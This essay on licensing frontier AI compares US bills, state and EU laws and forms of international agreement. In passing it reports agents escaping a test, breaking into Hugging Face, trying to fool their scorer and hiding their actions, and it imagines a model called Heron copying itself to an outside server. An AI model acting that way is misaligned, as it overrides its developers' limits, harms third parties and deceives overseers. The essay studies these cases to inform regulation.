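In the United States, an airline cannot carry passengers on a new type of aircraft until the Federal Aviation Administration certifies the design, and a drug company cannot sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. Supporters of licensing want similar rules for frontier AI. Companies could keep building more capable models, but someone outside the company would decide whether each one was safe enough to use.

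Supporters of these measures have to believe that tests can tell a dangerous model from a safe one, and that officials or outside testers will make better decisions than a company with money at stake. They don't need to believe that superintelligence is close or that it would probably kill everyone.

### One model's path through a licensing system

The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House, contains nearly every step of a licensing system except the license. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes how the bill would work. Suppose a large company plans to train a model called Heron with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

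The bill's threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips at full capacity would pass it after about 12 days and finish training Heron after 58. But the company has duties from the first day, because the bill covers any developer that has started a training run of that size.

The company gives notice by registering with a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It also publishes a safety framework explaining what it counts as a catastrophic risk, how it protects the model from theft, and how it decides whether to release the model or use it internally.

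A proposal by Amodei lists four subjects for testing: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The July bill doesn't list particular tests.

An auditor checks once a year that the company has followed its framework. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending must also hire an independent verification organization, a private body that the government licenses. The verifier can see unredacted records at any time and judges whether the safeguards are good enough.

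"Good enough" means that Heron's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines that risk as a foreseeable chance that the model contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The verifier would have to weigh possible medical discoveries against a small chance of mass death. Bostrom, Jones and Yudkowsky reach very different answers when they make that comparison. Two honest verifiers could also disagree about Heron, and the company chooses which one to hire.

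In a licensing system, an official would now approve Heron, approve it with conditions, such as filters that block questions about pathogens, or refuse it. Under the July bill, the company could release Heron without approval if it published a report on the model's capabilities and risks by the day of release.

Suppose three months later Heron escapes its developer's control and copies itself to an outside server. The company must report this as a critical safety incident. If the verifier concludes a catastrophe is imminent, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend Heron's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final order lasts 90, and each renewal of a final order requires a new finding of danger. The company can demand a fast hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court.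 Defying an order costs up to $10 million a day for each violation, and willful defiance is a crime.

A recall works only if the company still controls the model. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes a separate bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. If the company had let people download Heron, it could not recall or shut down their copies under either bill. The FAA, by contrast, can ground every aircraft of a type because it knows who owns them.

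### The three proposals in Congress

OpenAI openly argued for licensing in 2023, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes, but Washington then turned against rules that might slow the industry. Interest revived in 2026. In June, Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a 269-page draft that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, 2026). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its override of state laws made it harmful on balance. He argues for fixing it in *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026). Obernolte then introduced the July bill. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let Washington block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

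By early December there were three proposals. Trahan published a revised FRONTIER summary on 19 November, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy had circulated a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three.

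| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | New regulator in the Commerce Department | New regulator in the Commerce Department | New regulator in the Commerce Department |
| Who tests | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Trigger | Training above 10²⁶ FLOP (July text) | Release of an advanced model | Internal use or release of a frontier model |
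| Power to block | Orders against dangerous models | No release without approval | Commerce Secretary can block unacceptably dangerous models |
| Penalties and liability | Fines of up to $1 million a day for most violations (July text) | No liability rules reported | Developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties |
| State law | Stronger state laws survive | Stronger state laws survive | Stronger state laws survive |
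| Status and start date | Summary revised in November; July text allowed 180 days for the main rules | Introduced 3 December | Draft; emergency orders almost at once, most rules after 18 months |

Only MONITOR creates a full licensing system. FRONTIER sets no binding federal safety standards, so a company would mostly be accountable for following a framework it wrote itself. SAFE goes furthest, requiring models to meet government standards and letting a federal center, CAISI, limit how fast capabilities grow. CAISI could also require "meaningful human oversight" of AI development, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

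Maloy, a Utah Republican and one of SAFE's three sponsors, says the companies should be able to show that they have done the necessary work before their systems go into wide use (Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

The 18-month delay is a serious weakness. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest run will use 11 times as much by the time most of SAFE's rules take effect. The Secretary could issue emergency orders sooner, but would not yet have the evaluations that are supposed to show when an order is needed. All three proposals will also need to be reintroduced when a new Congress meets in January 2027.

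### What the US government already approves

No U.S. federal law requires companies to ask permission before releasing a model. In June, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. The order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026).

In practice the government has more control than that suggests. Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR's approval requirement would in effect formalize what the administration already does. For example, Mills reports that in June the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed export licenses for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found ways around their safeguards. It was the first time the United States had applied export controls directly to a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained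 model. An export license is not a safety license, and a company can serve American customers without one. But frontier companies sell worldwide and employ many foreign staff, so a refusal would be expensive. The White House has also set a deadline of 31 December for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors.

An informal system can start quickly, while legislation takes years. But it gives companies no published standard they can show they have met, and US law shields most export-control decisions from ordinary court review. Officials could favor a company they liked, or approve a dangerous model for a political ally. A statute would bind the government as well as the companies. The July FRONTIER Act, for example, would have made its emergency orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

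### The laws in Europe, California and New York

Three laws already deal directly with frontier models, though New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until January.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Who has the main safety duties | Developers of models presumed to pose systemic risk, normally those above 10²⁵ FLOP | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP with more than $500 million in yearly revenue | Much the same companies as in California |
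| Main duties | Test models, reduce serious risks, protect models from theft, report serious incidents | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 3 percent of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
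| Power over releases | Can restrict or recall a model after release | None | None |

The EU law is the strongest of the three. For a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue, the largest European fine would be $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California. The European Commission can also demand documents, test a model itself and order it off the European market. But a company doesn't need approval before releasing a model, and the Commission cannot stop it from training the model or selling it elsewhere.

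The Commission has used these powers cautiously since August. It has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins and prepared for formal investigations. Those cases should show how far the Act's research exemption extends. If the exemption covers everything a company does before release, Europe may have no power over a model that causes damage during a test, even though it can punish a developer for selling a dangerous model.

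SB 53 and the RAISE Act rely on disclosure. They followed the veto of California's SB 1047, after which state legislators moved away from liability and toward transparency (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Illinois has since passed a similar law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws.

These laws make a company's own promises enforceable. If Heron's developer publishes a framework that says it will not release a model without certain safeguards, and then releases one without them, California can fine it. But a company may write a vague framework, or revise a strict one if it publishes its reasons.

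The reporting rules also have gaps. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the state laws generally count a safety failure as a critical incident only if it causes actual harm, such as death or injury. An aviation regulator would want to hear about near misses too. The state laws make an exception for models that use deception to evade their developer's controls, which can count even if nobody is harmed. The agents that attacked Hugging Face hurt nobody, so whether California law required OpenAI to report the attack may depend on that exception.

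California can still fix some of this through how it applies the law. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that those choices will matter in the rest of the country and abroad, which seems right while Congress has passed nothing.

### The case for binding rules

Until recently Anthropic asked only for transparency. Amodei says that in 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules would have created paperwork and missed the real risks. By June 2026 he thought evidence of the dangers had arrived. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he points above all to his company's Mythos Preview, whose hacking abilities could threaten banks, infrastructure and national security.

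He proposes to regulate frontier models much as the FAA regulates aircraft. A government agency, or private testers that the government authorizes and inspects, would examine every model above a compute threshold. The government could block or reverse a release only because of the four risks he names, with safeguards against arbitrary or politically motivated decisions. He accepts the standard objection that regulators often lack the information to weigh costs and benefits well, and he keeps the list of risks short partly for that reason.

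The problem with Amodei's argument for waiting until 2026 is that legislation takes longer than the next generation of models, so anyone who waits for each danger to become clear before designing a rule for it will keep falling behind. He admits in the essay that even the early government actions he welcomes are at least a year behind the technology, and he says that some future models may call for rules closer to those for nuclear materials. He advised against getting ahead of the evidence, but three months later, after the Hugging Face attack, he was asking for a slowdown.

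In September, a broader group made up of Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organizations wrote to Senate leaders asking for "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards" set by the government rather than companies. They also want compulsory independent audits, examination of models before both internal use and release, and freedom for states to go further. The signers include Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Malo Bourgon of MIRI also signed, although MIRI wants a halt, so some people see licensing as a minimum on the way to something stricter.

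The letter's signers argue that companies have lost the right to set their own rules. The weakness of most companies' voluntary frameworks supports this argument. Of the three proposals in Congress, SAFE is the closest to what the signers call for.

### Whether tests can detect danger

A license offers little protection if the tests it relies on miss the danger. Suppose testers give Heron 10,000 chances to break out of a sealed environment and it never tries. They can then be 95 percent confident that it would try less than about 3 times in 10,000. But if customers give Heron 10 million such chances a day, that rate could still mean up to about 3,000 attempts a day. Aviation regulators expect catastrophic failures less than once in a billion flight hours. To show with the same confidence that Heron's failure rate was below one in a billion, testers would need about 3 billion trials without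 a failure.

Aircraft engineers know how each part can fail, so they can calculate how often several parts would fail together. This lets aircraft makers estimate a failure rate without flying for billions of hours. Nobody can do the same calculation for a large AI model because its developers don't fully understand how it works.

Medicine is a better comparison, because doctors have long used drugs they only partly understood. A trial with a few thousand patients shows whether a drug usually helps, and regulators watch for rare side effects once it is on sale. Heron could similarly have a small release first, then a larger one if nothing went wrong. That would catch many ordinary failures, but it is much less reassuring about a failure that could kill thousands of people the first time it happened.

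Testing a model also poses a problem that drug trials don't, because the model may recognize the test and behave differently. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to fool their scorer. A model that reasons this way could behave well during a test without being safe.

Tests are better at finding abilities than at ruling out bad intentions. If Heron designs a working cyberattack during a test, the examiner knows it has that ability. The world learned of Mythos's hacking abilities when Anthropic announced the model in April, which gave governments some time to react. So a licensing system would probably stop a company from selling a model that obviously helps people make weapons, but it offers much weaker protection against a model that hides what it would do.

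Testing can also be dangerous, because developers often remove a model's safeguards to measure its full abilities, as OpenAI had done when its agents escaped. A law that requires more such tests without rules on where and how to run them could cause another incident.

### Models that companies never release

MONITOR's central rule requires approval before release, so it would not have applied to the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Amodei's June proposal has much the same gap because it concerns the power to block deployment.

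The July FRONTIER Act does better because it requires developers to report catastrophic risks that arise from internal use and lets the Secretary suspend that use. But OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents only after it was over, so a suspension would have come too late to protect Hugging Face. SAFE requires evaluators to test a model before the company uses it internally, but the first note on the agents' message board dates from a training run, and the attack took place during a test. Neither is internal use in the usual sense of employees using a finished model.

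To cover that case, the rules would have to apply as soon as a model runs with tools that could reach other computers. A regulator could not approve every such run, because a large company may carry out thousands. It could instead license the test environment, as governments do with laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The company would prove once that its environment was sealed and monitored, accept surprise inspections, and then run what it liked inside. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reports that the incident led Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia to seek containment rules in the bill.

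Containment rules would do less to limit AI that speeds up AI research, because a company could keep Heron fully contained and still use it to design a far more capable successor. Of the three proposals, only SAFE directly addresses this use.

### Whether a regulator could keep up

The July FRONTIER Act gives its new Under Secretary 180 days to write the main rules. The LessWrong post *the frontier act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill creates the office in a single line of its definitions. A regulator with a deadline and no staff will probably copy the industry's existing practices.

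Capacity matters even more if officials have to approve each model. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed one proposed federal framework and concluded that an approval requirement would work only to the extent that CAISI had the people and tools to keep pace with every frontier release. If officials fall behind, they can either delay models needlessly or approve them without adequate review.

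Reviewing frontier models would take a fairly small staff. Suppose five companies each submit six models a year, and each review takes ten people six weeks. That comes to 1,800 person-weeks of work, or about 40 full-time staff. Even five times as many would make a small agency. Hiring them would be difficult because they could earn several times a federal salary at the companies they inspect. Congress can allow higher pay, and has done so for bank regulators.

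Private verifiers could pay more, but they depend on the companies for income and hardly exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that with only about five frontier labs, government testing might be faster and more independent. SAFE has the better design on that question, provided Congress funds it.

The FAA's history shows the danger of a regulator depending too much on the companies it regulates. The agency let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and its officials did not fully understand a flight-control system that could push the plane's nose down. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft only after the second crash. The grounding lasted 20 months and is the kind of recall that supporters of licensing want for AI.

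### Whether liability could do the work

Some people would rather rely on lawsuits. Developers who had to pay for the harm their models caused would have a reason to take care, and officials would not have to guess in advance which precautions were best. A 2025 Senate bill would classify AI systems as products and let individuals, states and the federal government sue developers (summarized in Faegre Drinker's *California's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act & More Developments*, 2025). The September Senate draft includes a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions.

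To hold OpenAI liable for the Hugging Face attack under a duty of care, Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI had been careless. It could point to the monitoring that was not running. Under SAFE, OpenAI would be liable because its agents took an unintended action against another company. That is simpler for victims, and it encourages developers to take precautions that no court has yet required. But SAFE would not obviously cover a terrorist who used Heron to design a weapon, since the terrorist would have intended the result.

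Liability becomes a weaker deterrent as the possible harm grows, because a company cannot lose more than it has. Suppose a precaution costs $200 million and lowers the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 1 percent to 0.9 percent. It prevents $1 billion of expected damage, five times its cost. But if the company is worth $100 billion, the disaster would bankrupt it, and the precaution saves its owners only $100 million in expected losses. That is half of what the precaution costs, so they would do better financially to skip it.

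Compulsory insurance would narrow that gap. Insurers would inspect their customers and charge careless ones more, as they do with factories and ships. But they set prices from past losses, and there is no record of AI catastrophes. The United States requires insurance for nuclear plants but also caps their operators' liability, because no insurer would cover the worst accident.

Lawsuits are therefore most useful for harms on the scale of the Hugging Face attack, where the victim can find out who was responsible and the developer can afford to pay. The threat of a lawsuit could also make the other rules more effective, since it gives companies a reason to answer their auditors honestly. If a disaster would be large enough to bankrupt the developer, a government that wants more precautions has to require them before the model runs.

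## International agreements short of a ban

Most governments that want international rules for AI want to use the technology, not ban it, and want other countries to help keep it safe.

One reason is that an AI accident in one country can do damage in another. OpenAI's agents, for example, left thousands of messages on a German website. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, warned that a local failure could spread across borders. Governments also worry that competing countries will neglect safety, as in the race models discussed earlier.

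Countries without frontier companies have a further reason to want an agreement, because it is the main way they could influence how companies build AI. Kenya, for example, can regulate how businesses use a model inside its borders, but it has no authority over how OpenAI or DeepSeek trains one. The EU can threaten to shut a company out of its large market, but most countries are too small for that threat to matter.

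The table lists the forms an agreement could take, from the least binding to the most.

| Form | What states would hand over | Leading example | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared science | Experts' time and some data | UN scientific panel | Operating, advisory only |
| Hotlines and incident reports | Early news of their own failures | US–China incident channel | Agreed in September, triggers not public |
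| Common standards | Freedom to set their own tests | Britain's "Manchester Compact" | Proposed for 2027 |
| Red lines | The right to build or use certain systems | US–China understanding on military AI | Agreed in November, according to the US Treasury secretary |
| Inspection agency | Access to data centers and company secrets | An AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Proposed |
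| Joint development project | Chips, researchers and sole control of the results | A "CERN for AI" | Proposed |

### Shared science

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI, with 40 experts from all regions, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum where governments discuss the panel's work. Neither body can make rules. The Assembly scheduled meetings of the Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

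The panel reported in the summer that policymakers were struggling to keep up with AI (Moon, 2026, *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up*). On 21 September, two months after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, the panel published a brief on the attack. It found that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity, which was the immediate lesson, but it was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but said that uncertainty about one was not evidence of safety.

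Reports like this help governments that distrust each other agree on what happened. Chinese officials have little reason to accept an account of an OpenAI accident from OpenAI or an American nonprofit, but they might accept one written by scientists from every region.

The UN's AI panel depends on what companies disclose, because it cannot demand transcripts or test models itself. Conflicts of interest could also undermine the trust it needs. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reports close ties between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Many scientists who know frontier AI well have such links, so the UN probably can't avoid them entirely, but it could publish them and keep the affected members from working on reports about those companies.

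### Hotlines and incident reports

On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States had proposed a channel for it and China to notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. George Chen, a consultant quoted in Sedensky's *Bessent* (2026), thinks other countries may copy the idea. By the end of that week Trump and Xi had agreed to the channel and to a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. The White House announced both, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirmed them from the Chinese side. Bessent also expects the two governments to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

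If AI agents escaped from a test in California and broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might conclude that the US military was attacking. A prompt warning from Washington could prevent retaliation and help engineers shut the agents out.

Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would lead either government to use the channel. A government could also abuse it by blaming a deliberate attack on a rogue AI. And a hotline is useless if the other side doesn't answer, as when China declined a call from the American defense secretary in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The two countries also addressed that problem at the September summit by agreeing to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety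 channel* (2026).

An effective hotline needs domestic laws that make companies monitor their agents and report incidents quickly, because governments can share only what they know. OpenAI took days to discover that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. If the victim had been Chinese, American officials could not have alerted the Chinese government during that time.

The rules for reporting nuclear accidents offer a model for what countries could report about AI. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days, until after Swedish instruments had detected the fallout. Five months later, governments adopted a convention that requires a country to report any nuclear accident that could send dangerous radiation across a border. An AI agreement could similarly require a report whenever AI agents run without permission on computers in another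 country.

Mistrust will limit how much the US and Chinese governments share. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that experts see room for cooperation on cybersecurity and crisis management despite accusations of AI theft. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the United States kept chip export controls out of its proposal. That probably made agreement easier, but loosening those controls was one of Xi's main aims at the summit. The US Commerce Department tightened them in November, the same week Trump and Xi met again.

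### Common standards and the Manchester Compact

When countries test models in different ways, one government can't rely on another's results, and a model that fails in one place may pass elsewhere. With a common standard, British and Japanese testers would test in the same way whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, and use the same pass mark. Since 2024 a network of government AI institutes has run joint tests. Its members include the United States, Britain, Japan and Kenya, but not China.

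The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to go further. On 30 November he called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain will pursue when it leads the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. Burnham's Prime Minister's Office (2026), in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
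- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept away from bad actors.

None of this has been agreed. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the government, is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December. Burnham has also offered the institute's help to other countries.

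The second and third guardrails are the easiest to turn into rules, because an inspector can check whether a company reported an incident or gave outside experts access. The first depends on science that doesn't yet exist. The institute has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Standards based on those methods would catch careless developers, but a company could meet all of them and still lose control of a model.

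Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that the Compact also needs the United States and China. Both belong to the G20, but the G20 works by consensus and its declarations are not legally binding. The White House opposes new global bodies for AI, so the version of the Compact most likely to succeed is a set of shared tests that each country applies through its own institutions.

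### Red lines

A red line forbids a particular use of AI or a particular behavior by an AI system and leaves everything else legal. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, urging governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. Its organizers gave examples of what these could prohibit, such as letting AI control nuclear weapons and building systems that copy themselves without human approval. Governments have not agreed on a general set of red lines.

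The United States and China have come closest to agreement on military AI. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, Bessent said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own.

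Neither country gave up much, since its generals presumably want to stay in command. The promise is also hard to check. An officer who has ten seconds to approve an AI-generated target list is technically involved, and nobody outside the command center could tell how carefully the officer read the list.

Amodei has suggested starting with a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids states from making them by any method, so a new agreement would add most if it required developers to test whether their models can help make these weapons and to block them from doing so.

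Broad principles attract more signatures but require less. In September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. A company could claim to meet that standard with an off switch it had never tested. A stricter rule might require developers to show in a yearly drill that they can shut down every copy of a model within an hour. That rule would in effect forbid open-weight models, because a developer cannot shut down copies that other people have downloaded. China would probably reject it for that reason.

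### An inspection agency

Inspectors could check whether countries keep such promises. People who want an international agency for this usually have in mind something like the IAEA, which inspects nuclear sites around the world. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested an equivalent for superintelligence. In September 2026, a candidate to lead the UN called for AI regulation similar to that for nuclear weapons (AFP, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026).

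Member states would have to let foreign inspectors into data centers, where they might learn company or military secrets. The agency would also have to work faster than the IAEA, which aims to detect the theft or diversion of enough plutonium for a bomb within about a month. A large cluster can finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in under two weeks, so inspectors who visited monthly could miss it. They would need to stay on site or use the chip monitoring described earlier.

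Another kind of agency would inspect regulators instead of companies. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well each country supervises its airlines, and the United States restricts flights by airlines from countries that fall short of the organization's standards. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a similar system for AI in 2023. Each government would inspect its own companies, an international body would audit the government's work, and a country that failed could lose access to foreign markets or chips.

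This would keep company secrets within the country, so more governments might accept it. But it relies on honest regulators, and would be little use against a secret government project, which the country's own regulator would help to hide.

### A joint development project

Countries could build the most advanced AI together instead of supervising competing labs. Supporters call this a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory. Members would pool chips and researchers and share control of the resulting models. If private frontier labs had to join or stop, the project would also end the race. But it would need the same kind of enforcement as a ban, since one lab outside the project could restart the race.

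The closest thing to a precedent among rivals is ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France. China, the EU, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States agreed in 2006 to build it, and they have kept working together despite wars and sanctions. They first hoped to switch it on in 2016. Under the schedule announced in 2024, research will start in 2034.

AI would be harder to share than fusion. ITER's members are decades from a commercial power plant, so none of them loses much by waiting for the others. But a country that learned to build superintelligence in a joint laboratory could take the knowledge home and use it alone. The project's managers would also control the world's most powerful AI, so members would have to agree in advance on who could give the managers orders. A joint project limited to safety research would avoid both problems and could start much sooner, but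 it would do nothing to slow the race to build superintelligence.

### The September meetings at the United Nations

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for the "responsible pacing" of AI in his farewell address to world leaders on 22 September. He also warned against "killer robots", weapons that select and attack targets without human control. A secretary-general can't require states to do anything, and Guterres's term ends on 31 December.

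The next day France convened a Security Council meeting on AI, where the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Hugging Face spoke. According to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Amodei proposed building cooperation in stages. Countries would begin with small agreements that everyone could accept, such as the one on biological weapons. They would then develop ways to verify each other's commitments, and finally a global alert system. Altman asked for international standards, fast and accurate incident reports, and secure channels for sharing them.

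The two chief executives made a useful concession by asking governments to constrain their companies. But ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) notes that both companies had first called for slower development less than two weeks earlier and had released new models since then.

ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that member states were divided. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, agreed with the companies that preventing disaster could not be left to them, and the French foreign minister compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age. The US representative opposed any new global structure that would constrain AI. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said countries should be free to choose their technology and warned against forming cliques that force others to take sides.

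The Security Council can pass resolutions that bind every UN member, but the United States and China can each veto them. Given those two speeches, a binding resolution on frontier AI is very unlikely in the near future.

### China's organization and its motives

In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which it had proposed a year earlier. None of its 29 member countries is a major Western democracy. Beijing promotes it to developing countries as a way to share AI instead of letting a few American companies dominate.

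China has several reasons to want such a body. Countries that adopt its open-source models may later buy Chinese chips and cloud services, and they may support Chinese proposals when governments negotiate technical standards. The organization also gives China allies against export controls. Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". This concern is real for a country that cannot train its own frontier model, and it also helps Beijing argue against export controls.

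China may also be worried about losing control of AI. Xi said at the White House that AI development must always remain "under human control". A few hours earlier, Trump had written that he wanted to leave AI exactly where it is and that this was China's position too. The two statements are compatible, because Xi's principle doesn't commit China to any particular limit.

China's support for open models makes strict agreements difficult, but there is a safety argument for that support, because the open model that Hugging Face used against OpenAI's agents came from China. China seems likely to accept incident reports and military red lines before it accepts limits on open models. It may want better access to chips in return for agreeing to anything more.

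### Three precedents

| | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Biological Weapons Convention | Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1970 | 1975 | 1989 |
| Who checks | IAEA inspectors | Nobody | Governments report, and scientists measure the atmosphere |
| What members gain | Help with civilian nuclear technology | Little beyond other members' promises | Trade with other members, and aid for poorer countries |
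| Record | Nine nuclear-armed states today | A vast secret Soviet program | About 99 percent of the controlled chemicals phased out |

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. American promises to defend countries such as Japan and West Germany and inspections both contributed to that result. Inspections work because a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which is difficult to make and possible to track.

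The inspectors also missed a secret weapons program that Iraq, a member of the treaty, ran in the 1980s. It came to light only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then gained wider powers to visit undeclared sites, but only in countries that accept them. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

Advanced chips, like enriched uranium, are scarce and hard to make. The comparison fails once a model exists, because a thief can copy a model, which is impossible with plutonium. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons, which many other countries still resent. An agreement that preserved the American and Chinese lead in AI would cause the same resentment.

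The Biological Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspection system. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly expanded a weapons program that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from one of its military plants and killed at least 66 people, and the Soviet government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Members of the convention spent six years negotiating an inspection system, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would expose American companies' secrets without catching cheaters.

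AI companies could make the same argument, and an inspector would find it similarly hard to tell permitted work from forbidden work. The main difference is that a weapons laboratory can fit inside an ordinary building, while frontier training still takes an enormous data center. Inspections of AI are therefore more practical, at least until training needs far less computing power.

The Montreal Protocol is the most successful of the three. A few companies made most of the chemicals destroying the ozone layer, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell substitutes. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with non-members, and rich members helped poorer ones pay for the change. Members can also tighten the protocol's limits by vote, without negotiating a new treaty. The protocol began in 1987 with a plan to halve production of the main chemicals, and by 1992 members had agreed that rich countries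 would stop producing them almost completely by 1996.

Scientists could also detect cheating. When emissions of one banned chemical rose after 2012, they traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the authorities there acted.

Like the ozone-depleting chemicals restricted by the Montreal Protocol, AI has few leading producers, and control over chips could be used to discourage countries from staying outside an agreement. But a company that gave up its most capable model would have no equally useful substitute to sell, and atmospheric measurements can't detect a secret training run as they can illicit chemical production. An AI agreement would therefore need inspectors and a stronger incentive to join than the Montreal Protocol did.

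### Whether such steps are too slow

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the September calls for coordination but said the urgency "requires practical solutions". In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), he asks every country to license AI companies immediately, make executives criminally liable for serious harm, and halt the development of recursive self-improvement. Countries would exclude companies that fail to meet basic safety requirements.

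The history of treaties supports his impatience. The IAEA's wider inspection powers date from 1997, which was 27 years after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect. Amodei worries about what AI agents could do within 6 to 12 months. Weak agreements may also make stronger ones less likely if leaders can sign a declaration and tell voters they have dealt with the problem.

Supporters of gradual steps reply that strict agreements depend on institutions that take years to build. The IAEA opened in 1957 and was already inspecting some reactors before the Non-Proliferation Treaty greatly expanded its role. The Montreal Protocol grew out of a 1985 convention that committed countries to research and further talks but required no cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals. Some people who want a halt partly agree. Peter Barnett of MIRI, for instance, recommends that the United States and China exchange information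 about their data centers now.

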